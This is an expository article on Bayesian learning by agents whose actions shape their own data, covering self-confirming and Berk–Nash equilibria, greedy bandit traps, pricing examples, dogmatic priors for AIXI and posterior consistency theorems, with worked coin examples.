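# Posterior self-consistency in agents that learn while acting

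## How an agent's beliefs, actions and data depend on one another

Posterior self-consistency is agreement between an agent's beliefs and the outcomes of the actions those beliefs lead it to take. The "posterior" is the set of probabilities the agent holds after updating on what it has seen. The subject spans economic theory, statistics and the theory of learning agents, and applies to any decision-maker that must act before it knows how the world responds, such as a shop setting a price without knowing demand, a doctor choosing between two treatments, or a program picking its next experiment. Such an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. A shop that charges ten dollars learns how many people buy at that price, but not how many would have bought at another. Because the shop chose the price based on its beliefs about demand, those beliefs also determined which facts about demand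 it would see.

Beliefs that agree with evidence of this sort can still be false. The shop may predict its sales perfectly at a price of ten dollars but be badly wrong about sales at two. Or every theory of demand it can consider may be too simple, and it will end up with the least bad one. Telling these cases apart takes a little probability theory, which we can introduce with coins.

### The loop

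*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) divides time into periods, each with three steps. First, the agent picks an action that is best given its current posterior. The world then returns an outcome, with probabilities that depend on the action and the true process. Finally, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update its posterior, which it carries into the next period.

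An agent's beliefs affect outcomes only through its actions. If the agent changes its mind but acts the same way, the probabilities of the outcomes stay the same. A change in belief therefore affects the evidence the agent receives only if it changes the agent's behaviour.

Which action is "best" depends on whether the agent values learning. A myopic agent takes the action with the highest expected immediate payoff, while a forward-looking agent may accept a lower payoff now to gain information it can use later. The loop does not require the agent to optimise. Esponda and Pouzo point out that much of their analysis also covers agents that choose badly, provided that their rule for choosing responds to beliefs in a reasonably regular way.

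### Updating on a coin

Suppose an agent watches a coin whose tosses each give a success or a failure, and considers only two hypotheses, that the success rate is 0.7 or that it is 0.3. These two hypotheses make up its *model class*, the set of hypotheses to which it gives a positive probability. A rate of 0.5 is outside the class, and no run of tosses can give it a positive probability, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability, which is zero.

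The *prior* is the agent's probabilities before it has seen any data, say one half for each rate. The *likelihood* is the probability that a model assigns to the outcome that occurred. For a success, that is 0.7 under one model and 0.3 under the other. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's probability by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$\mu_{t+1}(\theta)=\frac{q_\theta(y_t\mid a_t)\,\mu_t(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}q_{\theta'}(y_t\mid a_t)\,\mu_t(\theta')}$$

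$\mu_t(\theta)$ is the probability of model $\theta$ in period $t$, and $q_\theta(y_t\mid a_t)$ is the likelihood of outcome $y_t$ after action $a_t$. One success raises the probability of the 0.7 model from 0.5 to 0.7, and a second raises it to about 0.84.

The arithmetic is simpler in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities, because multiplication becomes addition. Each success adds ln(7/3), about 0.85, to the log-odds of the 0.7 model against the 0.3 model, and each failure subtracts the same amount, so only the surplus of successes over failures matters, not their order. The agent started from even odds, and seven successes in ten tosses give a surplus of four. The odds are now (7/3)⁴, or roughly 30 to 1, in favor of the 0.7 model, which is a probability of about 0.97.

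### How fast evidence accumulates

If the true rate is 0.7, the log-odds rise by 0.85 on seven tosses in ten and fall by 0.85 on the other three. The average gain is about 0.34 per toss. This number is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, of the 0.3 model from the truth: the average log-likelihood advantage of the true distribution over the model, on data that come from the true distribution. For a coin with true rate $\theta^*$ and a model with rate $\theta$ it is

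$$KL(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)=\theta^*\ln\frac{\theta^*}{\theta}+(1-\theta^*)\ln\frac{1-\theta^*}{1-\theta}$$

The divergence is zero when the model matches the truth and positive otherwise. Swapping the model and the truth can change its value, so it is not a distance in the strict sense. For example, the divergence is 0.51 when the model's rate is 0.9 and the true rate is 0.5, but 0.37 when the model's rate is 0.5 and the true rate is 0.9.

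KL divergence is useful because it also covers the case in which no model is right. Suppose the true rate is 0.6 but the agent still considers only 0.7 and 0.3. The divergence is about 0.02 for the 0.7 model and 0.19 for the 0.3 model. The difference, 0.17, is the *drift*, the expected change in the log-odds per toss, here in favour of 0.7. The agent therefore grows more and more certain of 0.7, as it would if the coin really did land on success 70% of the time. Its confidence alone can't distinguish the two cases, so it also has to compare the frequency it predicts with the frequency it sees.

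Esponda and Pouzo give a similar example with a fair coin and an agent that allows for rates of 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Its posterior settles on 0.6, the model with the smallest divergence. In 1966, the statistician Robert Berk proved more generally that, for independent draws from a fixed distribution and under regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on the models with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, whether or not the truth is among them. The posterior need not settle on a single model. If the coin is fair and the agent allows only for 0.25 and 0.75, the two models have the same divergence, so the drift is zero and the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty of one and near-certainty of the other.

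### Data that arrive anyway and data the agent selects

So far, the agent has had no effect on how the coin lands. Similarly, a forecaster's predictions don't affect the rainfall. Economists call such data exogenous, and Berk's theorem is about data of this kind. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) describe their statistical contribution as extending such results from agents that learn passively to agents whose actions shape the data they observe, which economists call endogenous data.

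An agent can toss one of two coins each period and earns a dollar for each success. Its two models assign the first coin success rates of 0.7 and 0.3, and both assign the second coin a rate of 0.5. Each toss of the first coin moves the log-odds between the models up or down by 0.85. A toss of the second leaves them unchanged because both models give the outcome the same probability. A myopic agent tosses the first coin as long as it considers 0.7 the more likely rate. Once it considers 0.3 more likely, it switches to the second coin, and its log-odds stay fixed from then on. Two agents with the same models and coins can therefore receive different amounts of evidence because they started with different priors or because one of them had a bad first toss.

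The measure of fit changes too. With exogenous data each model has one KL divergence from the truth, and the ranking of models never moves. With self-chosen data each model has a separate divergence for every action, and what governs the posterior in the long run is the average over the actions the agent actually takes:

$$\bar K(\theta,\sigma)=\sum_a \sigma(a)\,KL\big(Q(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\big)$$

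In this formula, $\sigma(a)$ is the long-run share of periods in which the agent takes action $a$, $Q$ is the true process, and $Q_\theta$ is the process according to model $\theta$. The models with the smallest average form the *best-fit set*. When the agent's behaviour changes, the weights $\sigma(a)$ change, and a different model may fit best. Behaviour in turn depends on beliefs, so the two can settle only where each sustains the other. Researchers therefore look for such pairs of belief and behaviour, which are called fixed points.

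### Matching the data, fitting them best, and being true

Three claims about an agent's beliefs are easy to confuse: that the beliefs match exactly what the agent sees, that they are only the best fit its model class allows, and that they are true.

An agent can toss a red coin with a success rate of 0.8 or a blue coin with a rate of 0.4. It is certain that the two rates are equal, so its model class contains every possible success rate but always assigns the same one to both coins. If it tosses only the red coin, its posterior settles on 0.8. This exactly matches the observed frequency for the only action the agent takes, so the average divergence is zero. But the agent also expects a rate of 0.8 from the blue coin, which is false. Economists call beliefs like this self-confirming.

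If the agent tosses the two coins equally often, its posterior settles on 0.6, halfway between the true rates. This is the best-fitting shared rate, but it is wrong for both coins, and the average divergence stays at about 0.09 however long the agent continues. Separate tallies of these data for red and blue would reveal the error, but Bayes' rule does not make the agent keep them, because its model class treats the colour of the coin as irrelevant. Economists call it a Berk–Nash equilibrium when behaviour is optimal under a best-fitting belief and also generates the data that the belief fits best. Both habits of tossing qualify, because an agent that thinks the coins are alike has no reason to prefer either coin, and so no reason to change its behaviour.

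Truth is a stricter condition than either of these, because it requires the model to have zero divergence for every action the agent could take, including those it never takes. An agent that allowed for two separate rates, and tossed each coin often enough, would arrive at the true rates of 0.8 and 0.4. True beliefs match whatever data the agent collects, and beliefs that match the data exactly are a best fit. Neither converse holds, and most of the confusion in this subject comes from assuming that one does.

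### Two meanings of "self-consistent"

Papers use similar terms for two different conditions, which makes them easy to confuse. *Curiosity is Knowledge* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that choose actions by weighing expected information against expected cost. It defines "self-consistent learning" to mean that, with probability one, the posterior ends up with all its weight on the true parameter. Economists use similar terms for a fixed point. *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (2026), for instance, defines equilibrium by "fixed-point consistency between actions and conjectures", and its consistency condition requires only that each player's conjecture have the smallest KL divergence available given what everyone does. The agent that believes in 0.6 for both coins meets this condition, but it has failed to learn by the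 standard of Li and colleagues.

Convergence to the truth is a property of a learning process over time, whereas being a fixed point is a property of a single pair of belief and behaviour. Finding a fixed point therefore does not show whether any learning process would lead to it.

From here on, *self-consistency* is used as economists use it, to mean that an agent's beliefs match the outcomes of the actions they guide, either exactly or as closely as the available models allow. *Posterior consistency* is the statistical term for convergence to the true model. *Self-confirming* describes only beliefs that correctly predict the outcomes of the actions the agent takes but may be wrong about the outcomes of other actions. Esponda and Pouzo warn that macroeconomists sometimes use this last term more loosely, calling an equilibrium self-confirming even when the agents' models are misspecified,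 meaning that the true process is not in the model class.

### Where the fixed-point idea came from

Frank Hahn proposed the idea before its mathematics was developed, in his inaugural lecture at Cambridge, *On the notion of equilibrium in economics* (Hahn, 1973). In the textbook definition, equilibrium was a state in which everyone's plans are compatible. Hahn added the condition that the signals people receive must give them no reason to change their theories of the market, and hence their actions. Later writers summarize this by saying that learning is exhausted in equilibrium.

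Hahn held that a theory must be "sufficiently and systematically falsified" before someone gives it up, and he looked to statistical decision theory to make that phrase precise. Levine (1999) objected in a critical survey, *The Notion Of Equilibrium In Microeconomic Theory*, that the phrase never became precise, because Hahn wanted the actual frequencies of prices to lie "closely enough" to the ones people expected without saying how close that was. The objection is fair, and the later best-fit approach avoids it by dropping the threshold. It selects the model in the class that is closest to the truth, however far from the truth that model is.

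Kenneth Arrow and Jerry Green came closer to a formal theory in an unpublished paper, also from 1973. They distinguished the game people are playing from the game they think they are playing, and required the whole distribution of outcomes, not just the average, to match what people anticipated. They asked when such an equilibrium could exist and whether people who started with other beliefs could learn to reach it. According to Esponda and Pouzo, Arrow and Green proved neither that an equilibrium exists in general nor that learning leads to one, and they allowed for fewer kinds of error than later work does. Alan Kirman's 1975 model made the misspecification explicit by giving firms mistaken theories of their own market. None of these economists made systematic use of Berk's theorem, which was already several years old and described where the beliefs of such firms would concentrate if their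 data were exogenous.

In 1977 Hahn described conjectural equilibria, in which people have to guess the terms on which they can trade and the economy generates signals consistent with their guesses. Backhouse (2020) explains in *Economic theory in an imperfect world* that Hahn accepted that the guesses could be partly arbitrary and that equilibrium would not necessarily remove the arbitrariness. In *Information, Dynamics and Equilibrium*, Hahn (1987) worked through examples with Bayesian learners and concluded that the equilibrium an economy reaches generally depends on its history. In *Comportamento razionale ed equilibrio nei giochi e nelle situazioni sociali*, Battigalli (2012) describes his 1987 undergraduate thesis as the first game-theoretic analysis of conjectural equilibrium, which is closely related to what Drew Fudenberg and David Levine named self-confirming equilibrium in 1993.

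## Wrong beliefs about actions the agent no longer tries

An agent can hold a false belief forever about an action it has stopped taking, even if the true model is in its model class and it applies Bayes' rule correctly. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) gave the standard definition of this situation. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct along the path of play, meaning in the situations that actually arise. Nash equilibrium also requires players to be right about what would happen if they acted differently.

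For a single agent facing an unknown process, behaviour $\sigma$ and belief $\mu$ are self-confirming if every action the agent takes has the highest expected payoff under $\mu$, and if

$$Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)=Q(\cdot\mid a)\quad\text{whenever }\mu(\theta)>0\text{ and }\sigma(a)>0$$

Every model that still has positive probability gives the right outcome probabilities for every action the agent takes. The models may disagree with one another about the other actions, or all be wrong about them. Further data therefore change neither the agent's posterior nor its behaviour. Esponda and Pouzo stress that this is not inherently related to misspecification.

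The error depends on the agent not seeing what the other actions would have brought. A shop can't see how much it would have sold at a different price, but an investor can look up how the shares they didn't buy have performed. In games, too, the problem goes away if players see their opponents' complete strategies after each round. Fairly simple learning rules then ensure that play can settle only at an equilibrium, according to the review *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009).

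### An option that looks worse than it is

The agent in the earlier example tosses one of two coins each period and earns a dollar for each success. It knows that coin A succeeds half the time. Coin B's success rate is either 0.7 or 0.3, and the agent gives 0.7 a prior probability of 0.4. The true rate is 0.7, so B earns an average of 20 cents more per period. But the agent expects B to succeed at a rate of 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46, so if it is myopic, it picks A. A's results carry no information about B, so the agent never revises its belief about B and keeps picking A. It predicts A's success rate correctly but forgoes an average of 20 cents a period forever.

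If the agent gives the higher rate any probability up to one half, not just 0.4, A is at least as attractive as B and the belief is self-confirming. For an agent that keeps taking B, only certainty that its rate is 0.7 is self-confirming, because the 0.3 model predicts B's results wrongly. Experience therefore corrects an agent that overrates B, since it tries B and sees the results, but not one that underrates B and so avoids it.

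Starting on B doesn't solve the problem, because a myopic agent optimistic enough to begin with B still gives it up once failures exceed successes by $k$. If the agent's prior probability for the 0.7 rate is 0.6, then $k$ is 1, because a single failure lowers that probability to 0.39. With a prior of 0.8, $k$ is 2, and with a prior of 0.9 it is 3.

Let $x$ be the probability that failures ever get one ahead of successes. The first trial fails with probability 0.3, which puts failures ahead. It succeeds with probability 0.7, and failures then have to gain two steps, which has probability $x^2$. So $x = 0.3 + 0.7x^2$, which has the solutions 1 and 3/7. The smaller one applies, because B succeeds more often than it fails, so failures may never get ahead. Getting $k$ ahead takes $k$ such steps, so the agent abandons B forever with probability $(3/7)^k$. That is 43% for $k=1$, 18% for $k=2$ and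 8% for $k=3$, which is the case for an agent that starts out 90% sure of the truth.

### Which problems trap a learner that never experiments

In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out exactly when this can happen. A bandit is a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average payoffs. The greedy algorithm fits a model to its data by least squares and takes the best action under that model, without deliberately experimenting. For problems with finitely many models and actions, it can get stuck on an inferior action if and only if the model class contains a *decoy*, a false model that recommends an inferior action and correctly predicts that action's average payoff. In the example above, the 0.3 model is a decoy because it recommends A and correctly predicts that A succeeds half the time.

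If there is a decoy and the algorithm starts with one sample of each action, it has a positive probability of taking the inferior action forever, so its expected loss grows in proportion to time. Without a decoy, the loss grows only logarithmically. The decoy in the example disappears if the agent knows that the two success rates add up to 1.2, because it can then infer from A succeeding half the time that B's rate is 0.7.

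Slivkins and colleagues found that the greedy algorithm fails on almost all instances of several standard families of problems, including those in which the average payoff is a linear function of the action's features. Their theorem guarantees only a minimum probability of failure, which may be very small. The algorithm does better when the circumstances of the choice vary enough from one period to the next, at least if payoffs depend on them linearly.

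A seller setting prices can be likely to fall into this trap. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a myopic seller who quotes a price $p$ to successive customers and knows that the chance of a sale is either $1.4-0.9p$ or $0.8-0.3p$. Both demand curves give a chance of one half at a price of 1, so the seller cannot learn which curve is right from sales at that price. The best price is 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second. A seller who gives the second curve a probability of two thirds charges exactly 1.

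Harrison and colleagues proved that the seller's belief can approach two thirds but never cross it. A seller that starts from even odds therefore never learns the truth if the second curve is right. If the first is right, their formula gives it a one-half chance of getting stuck. In simulations with 500 customers, it lost the profit that an informed seller would have made from about 27 of them, and the loss kept growing. This seller stays uncertain rather than becoming convinced of something false, and its uncertainty leads it to choose the one price that can't show which curve is right.

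### Why an agent that values learning may still stop

A forward-looking agent would consider that trying B might reveal a better option for all later periods. How much that is worth depends on its discount factor $\delta$, the value today of a dollar received next period. In the two-option example, we can work out the best policy exactly. The agent should stay on B while its probability for the 0.7 rate is above some threshold. Once it switches to A, it learns nothing more and never returns to B.

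To find the threshold, let $\varphi_\theta$ be the expected value today of a dollar paid when failures first get one ahead, if B's true rate is $\theta$. The argument that gave $x$ now gives

$$\varphi_\theta=\delta\,(1-\theta+\theta\,\varphi_\theta^2)$$

On average, the agent gains 20 cents per period on B if B's rate is 0.7 and loses 20 cents if it is 0.3. The discounted time the agent spends on B before quitting is proportional to $1-\varphi_\theta$, so B is worth trying when the odds in favour of a rate of 0.7 exceed $(1-\varphi_{0.3})/(1-\varphi_{0.7})$. The table applies this condition to an agent with a prior of 0.4.

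| Discount factor | Probability of the 0.7 rate above which B is worth trying | When the agent quits B | Chance that it ends up on A for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (myopic) | 0.50 | never starts | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | never starts | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 1 more failure than successes | 43% |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 2 more | 18% |
| 0.97 | 0.10 | 3 more | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 4 more | 3% |

Patience helps a lot, but the threshold is above zero for every discount factor below 1, so a long enough run of bad luck will make the agent quit. Such a run always has a positive probability.

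Economists first met this result in the theory of pricing. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, showed that a seller that experiments optimally with a finite list of prices may never learn what demand is like. With a finite list, each experiment has a minimum cost, because the seller must switch to a price that it considers worse by a definite amount. So one might hope that a seller free to change its price by a fraction of a cent would always find an experiment cheap enough to be worthwhile.

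McLennan (1984) showed in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run* that a seller who cares about future profit can still fail to learn its demand curve. The seller can charge any price and faces one of two linear demand curves, as in the example above. For some pairs of curves, its optimal price has a positive probability of converging to the price where the curves cross. Easley and Kiefer (1988) treated a much more general problem in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*. They showed that under general conditions the agent's beliefs converge, but not always to the truth. Learning everything is optimal in some cases and not in others.

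Very small experiments don't solve this problem because they yield very little information. *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2020) explains how this can draw an agent towards a belief at which it stops learning. When the agent's belief is close to the one at which it would choose the uninformative action, it chooses a nearly uninformative action, so its belief barely moves. Suppose that each observation either halves the distance to that belief or increases it by half. One step of each kind leaves three quarters of the distance, so the agent tends to approach that belief, and it learns less as it gets closer. The paper proves that such traps persist when the agent values the future, provided its discount factor is small enough. An agent with a discount factor close to 1 generally does better to avoid nearly uninformative actions. In McLennan's example, its optimal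 price jumps from one side of the crossing point to the other.

An agent can be rational and still give up the better option for good. Suppose many agents have a discount factor of 0.9, each with its own option B, and 40% of these options have a rate of 0.7, as the prior assumes. Every agent with a bad B eventually quits, and so do 43% of those with a good one. Of all the agents that quit, 22% have given up the better option. Each of them also assigned a 22% probability to the 0.7 rate when it quit, so their beliefs are accurate on average. Making them stay with B longer would lower their average discounted payoff, because for most of them B is the worse option.

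This defence depends on the accuracy of the prior. If 80% of the options were good, the agents would quit far too readily, and an agent that had settled on A would never see evidence that its prior was wrong. The defence also takes the agent's discount factor as given. Someone who cared more about the distant future than the agent does would want it to keep trying.

### A prior that makes every deviation look fatal

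A wide model class does not prevent these wrong beliefs either. The extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter that chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. It gives positive prior probability to every computable environment, so its model class contains the truth in any computable world. The prior probability of each environment depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, the reference computer that runs the agent's hypotheses as programs. For an agent that only predicts a sequence, this choice matters little because it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that no such limit holds for an agent that acts.

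The proof starts from any computable policy, such as "always choose A", and any ordinary universal prior. It constructs an environment that behaves as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again after the first deviation, an outcome called "hell". For a small $\varepsilon$, the "dogmatic" prior gives hell a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and the ordinary prior the remaining $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Hell and the ordinary prior make the same predictions as long as the agent follows the policy, so these probabilities never change. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent expects at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ from deviating. It therefore follows the policy whenever it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that deviating leads to hell, and would stick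 with an option that gave a reward of 1 only 2% of the time.

Leike and Hutter give the example of predicting a sequence of bits, with a reward for each correct prediction. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. The agent's estimate of its own future reward still converges to the truth, so its experience never gives it reason to suspect a problem.

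Patience makes the agent less willing to experiment here, unlike in the table. Trying B could cost the earlier agent only 20 cents a period, so a patient agent tried it for longer. Hell is permanent, so the more an agent cares about the future, the more the threat deters it. An AIXI that looks only one step ahead does learn to predict the bits, because it ignores punishment in later periods. Another exception is an agent that considers only environments in which no mistake is permanent, and that looks further and further ahead as time goes on. Its behaviour does become optimal.

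Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the Turing machine behind this prior is unnatural, but they point out that attempts to define a natural one have failed. The construction also doesn't depend much on the details of AIXI. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts it to other model classes by giving each environment a far more probable twin, which behaves identically as long as the agent follows the prescribed policy and punishes the agent if it deviates. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses the dogmatic prior as its main example of AIXI failing to become optimal. It suggests adding exploration, for instance through Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts on a model drawn at random from its posterior.

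### Whether mistakes undo the error

A common reply is that such errors are too easily corrected to matter. Real agents sometimes take an action by mistake, which economists call a tremble. Sooner or later a tremble makes the agent take the action it is wrong about, and it starts to get evidence about that action.

In the two-option example, the reply is correct. Suppose the myopic agent with a prior of 0.4 takes B by accident once in every 100 periods. When B has succeeded one more time than it has failed, the agent's probability that B's rate is 0.7 rises to 0.61, and it prefers B. This takes 2.5 accidental trials on average, or about 250 periods. The agent may return to A after later failures, but the accidents continue, and its posterior eventually settles on the truth. This can take a long time if accidents are rare. With one accident in 10,000 periods, the average wait is 25,000 periods,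 which costs the agent $5,000 at 20 cents per period.

Slips also have to be informative. If the seller stuck at a price of 1 accidentally charges 0.90, the chance of a sale is 0.59 under one demand curve and 0.53 under the other. Each such slip changes the log-odds by about 0.007 on average, compared with 0.34 for an accidental trial of B, so the seller needs nearly fifty times as many slips to learn as much.

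Some errors come to light only if two unlikely things happen together. Fudenberg and Levine (2006) illustrate this with the Code of Hammurabi, under which an accused person had to leap into the river. If the accused drowned, the accuser took their house; if the accused survived, the accuser was put to death. The rule relied on a false belief that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent. *Superstition and Rational Learning* argues that if the authorities had simply taught people that lightning strikes criminals, the belief would not have lasted. Patient young people would have committed a few crimes to see what happened, and found that crime does not attract lightning.

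The belief about the river is harder to test. Would-be criminals who experiment are punished, so they learn that crime leaves them worse off. The accuser, however, wrongly believes that the river would spare an innocent person and so expose a false accusation. An accuser can test this only after a crime. Because crimes are rare, the accuser would wait a long time to use what the test revealed, so even a patient accuser doesn't try it. Trembles do little to correct the belief because their probabilities multiply. If crimes and false accusations each happened only by accident, one time in a hundred, a test would occur once in 10,000 opportunities. Fudenberg and Levine conclude that wrong beliefs about events two steps away from normal behaviour should outlast those about events one step away, even when every action has some small probability.

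Under the dogmatic prior, if the agent deviates once and then receives any reward, the probability of the hell hypothesis drops to zero. But AIXI's model class also includes environments in which the punishment starts only at the second deviation, or the hundredth. If a prior puts most of its weight on punishment starting at the first deviation, most of the remainder on the second, and so on, then after each unpunished deviation the agent will still expect the next one to be punished. That expectation is sometimes justified, because some environments contain traps from which the agent can't escape. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent that explores enough to approach optimal behaviour on average in every computable environment, whatever its prior, but to do so it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

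## What a posterior needs to reach the truth on self-chosen data

The myopic agent that avoided coin B had the true model in its class and applied Bayes' rule correctly, yet it never learned that B was better. To reach the truth, an agent's prior also has to put enough weight near the truth, its actions have to produce different results under different hypotheses, and it has to keep taking such actions often enough. Statisticians worked out the requirement on the prior for data the agent does not influence. The other two requirements become demanding only when the agent chooses its own data.

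### Beliefs settle, but not always on the truth

Joseph Doob proved the oldest general result in 1949. It relies on the fact that an agent expects no change, on average, in its own beliefs. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.4 to B having a success rate of 0.7 and 0.6 to a rate of 0.3. It then expects a success with probability 0.46, which would raise the 0.4 to 0.61, and a failure with probability 0.54, which would lower it to 0.22. The average of these two updated beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.4. A process whose expected next value always equals its present value is a *martingale*, and a martingale that stays between fixed limits, as a probability must, converges with probability one. The agent therefore assigns probability one to its beliefs settling, whatever actions it takes.

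In the proof in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018), the posterior converges to what the agent would believe after seeing the whole infinite sequence of data. If the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and no two models in the class share a distribution, the long-run frequencies identify the true model and the posterior converges to it. When the agent chooses its data, the posterior still converges but may not reach the truth. An agent that has quit B sees only A's results from then on, so its belief about B stays where it was when the agent quit.

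The theorem has another limitation, which affects exogenous data too. "With probability one" refers to the agent's own predictions, as if nature had drawn the true model from the agent's prior. Esponda and Pouzo point out that this covers almost every model under the prior, but the truth may be one of the exceptions. In the extreme case, an agent certain of a single model satisfies the theorem but learns the truth only if that model is true. Miller replies that the theorem is still useful for a well-chosen prior. In a finite or countable class, a truth with positive prior probability can't be an exception. If the class is a continuum of success rates and the prior density is positive everywhere, the exceptions have a total length of zero, although the theorem doesn't identify them. But if the class contains every distribution over the whole numbers, for example, the exceptions can make up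 a very large part of it.

### Prior weight near the truth

In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz found conditions under which the posterior converges to the truth for a particular true model, not just for almost every one. She required the prior to give positive total probability, for every $\varepsilon>0$, to the models whose KL divergence from the truth is below $\varepsilon$. She also required that the data be able to separate the truth from the alternatives with an error that shrinks exponentially.

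Choi and Ramamoorthi (2008), in *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions*, explain the proof by writing the posterior probability of a set $A$ of wrong models as a ratio:

$$\mu_n(A)=\frac{\int_A R_n(\theta)\,\mu_0(d\theta)}{\int_\Theta R_n(\theta)\,\mu_0(d\theta)}$$

$R_n(\theta)$ is the likelihood of the first $n$ observations under $\theta$ divided by their likelihood under the truth. Models with a divergence below $\varepsilon$ have a log-likelihood that drops below the truth's by less than $\varepsilon$ per observation on average. The prior gives such models positive weight for every $\varepsilon > 0$, so the denominator shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The separation condition makes the numerator shrink exponentially, so the ratio goes to zero.

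Schwartz's choice of KL divergence to measure nearness matters. David Freedman had shown in 1963 that a posterior over distributions on the whole numbers can converge to the wrong one. For example, suppose an agent watches someone toss a fair coin and records how many tosses it takes to get each head. One of its models says the coin lands heads only a quarter of the time. Each of the others assumes a fair coin but caps the wait, so that model $N$ gives waits of up to $N$ tosses the correct relative probabilities and rules out longer ones. As $N$ grows, these models come as close to the truth as we like. But suppose their prior probabilities fall as fast as $\exp(-4^N)$. After 1,000 heads, the longest wait is typically around 11 tosses, which rules out every model with a lower cap. The remaining capped models have a combined prior weight of around $\exp(-4{,}000{,}000)$, while the quarter-heads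 model's likelihood is lower than the truth's by a factor of only about $\exp(288)$. The agent therefore becomes certain that the coin lands heads a quarter of the time. Schwartz's condition fails here because the truth allows waits that each capped model rules out, which makes every capped model's KL divergence from the truth infinite.

Persi Diaconis and Freedman later found similar failures when the agent wants to learn only one number, the centre of a distribution, but must also learn the distribution's shape. According to *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016), such examples convinced many statisticians that Bayesian methods were unfit for problems with infinitely many unknowns. Giving the truth any positive prior probability solves the problem in these examples, although Choi and Ramamoorthi show that convergence can then be slower than exponential. The rest of this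 section mostly assumes a finite or countable class in which the truth has positive prior probability, so any failure must come from the agent's actions rather than the prior.

### Actions that can tell the hypotheses apart

No amount of data can separate two models that predict the same results for everything the agent does. Suppose a red and a blue coin each have a success rate of either 0.4 or 0.8, which makes four models. Tossing only the red coin can't separate models that differ only in the blue coin's rate, and vice versa. An agent that tosses both can separate all four.

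*Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves this as a theorem for controllers that learn how a machine responds while they operate it. For each combination of the machine's state and the controller's input, it defines a "blind region", the set of false hypotheses that the results in that situation can't distinguish from the truth. The posterior converges to the truth if the truth has positive prior probability and the machine keeps returning to, or ever closer to, a set of situations where no hypothesis is in every blind region. Control engineers have long used a similar requirement, persistent excitation, that the inputs keep varying enough to reveal how the machine responds.

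The formal definition of a blind region is stricter than learning requires. It counts coins with success rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as impossible to tell apart by tossing, because the 0.5 distribution is an equal mixture of the other two. Repeated tosses do tell them apart, because their long-run frequencies differ. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient, but a controller that violates it may still learn the truth.

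### Why the odds can't keep moving against the truth

Take one wrong model $\theta$ and the true model $\theta^*$. By Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds of the wrong model by a ratio of likelihoods:

$$\frac{\mu_{t+1}(\theta)}{\mu_{t+1}(\theta^*)}=\frac{\mu_t(\theta)}{\mu_t(\theta^*)}\cdot\frac{q_\theta(y_t\mid a_t)}{q_{\theta^*}(y_t\mid a_t)}$$

The agent's rule for picking actions doesn't appear here. Du, Nair and Janson (2025) explain in *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data* that the rule cancels because, given what the agent has seen so far, it chooses each action with the same probability under every model. This would not hold if the action depended on something that carries information about the truth but is missing from the agent's record.

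Under the true process, the average of the likelihood ratio for any action $a$ is

$$\sum_y q_{\theta^*}(y\mid a)\,\frac{q_\theta(y\mid a)}{q_{\theta^*}(y\mid a)}=\sum_y q_\theta(y\mid a)=1$$

If a coin's true success rate is 0.7 and a wrong model puts it at 0.3, a success multiplies the wrong model's odds relative to the truth by 3/7 and a failure multiplies them by 7/3. The average multiplier is 0.7 × 3/7 + 0.3 × 7/3 = 1. It is below 1 if the wrong model gives some probability to outcomes that never occur. A wrong model's odds are therefore a nonnegative martingale under the truth, or fall on average, however the agent chooses its actions. The odds can still shrink towards zero in most histories, while a few unlucky histories with enormous odds keep the average at its starting value.

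Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a nonnegative martingale has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. In the example with option B, an agent quits B once it has seen $k$ more failures than successes. Those extra failures multiply the odds against the truth by $(7/3)^k$, so Ville's inequality limits the probability of quitting to $(3/7)^k$, which is exactly the value the direct calculation gave.

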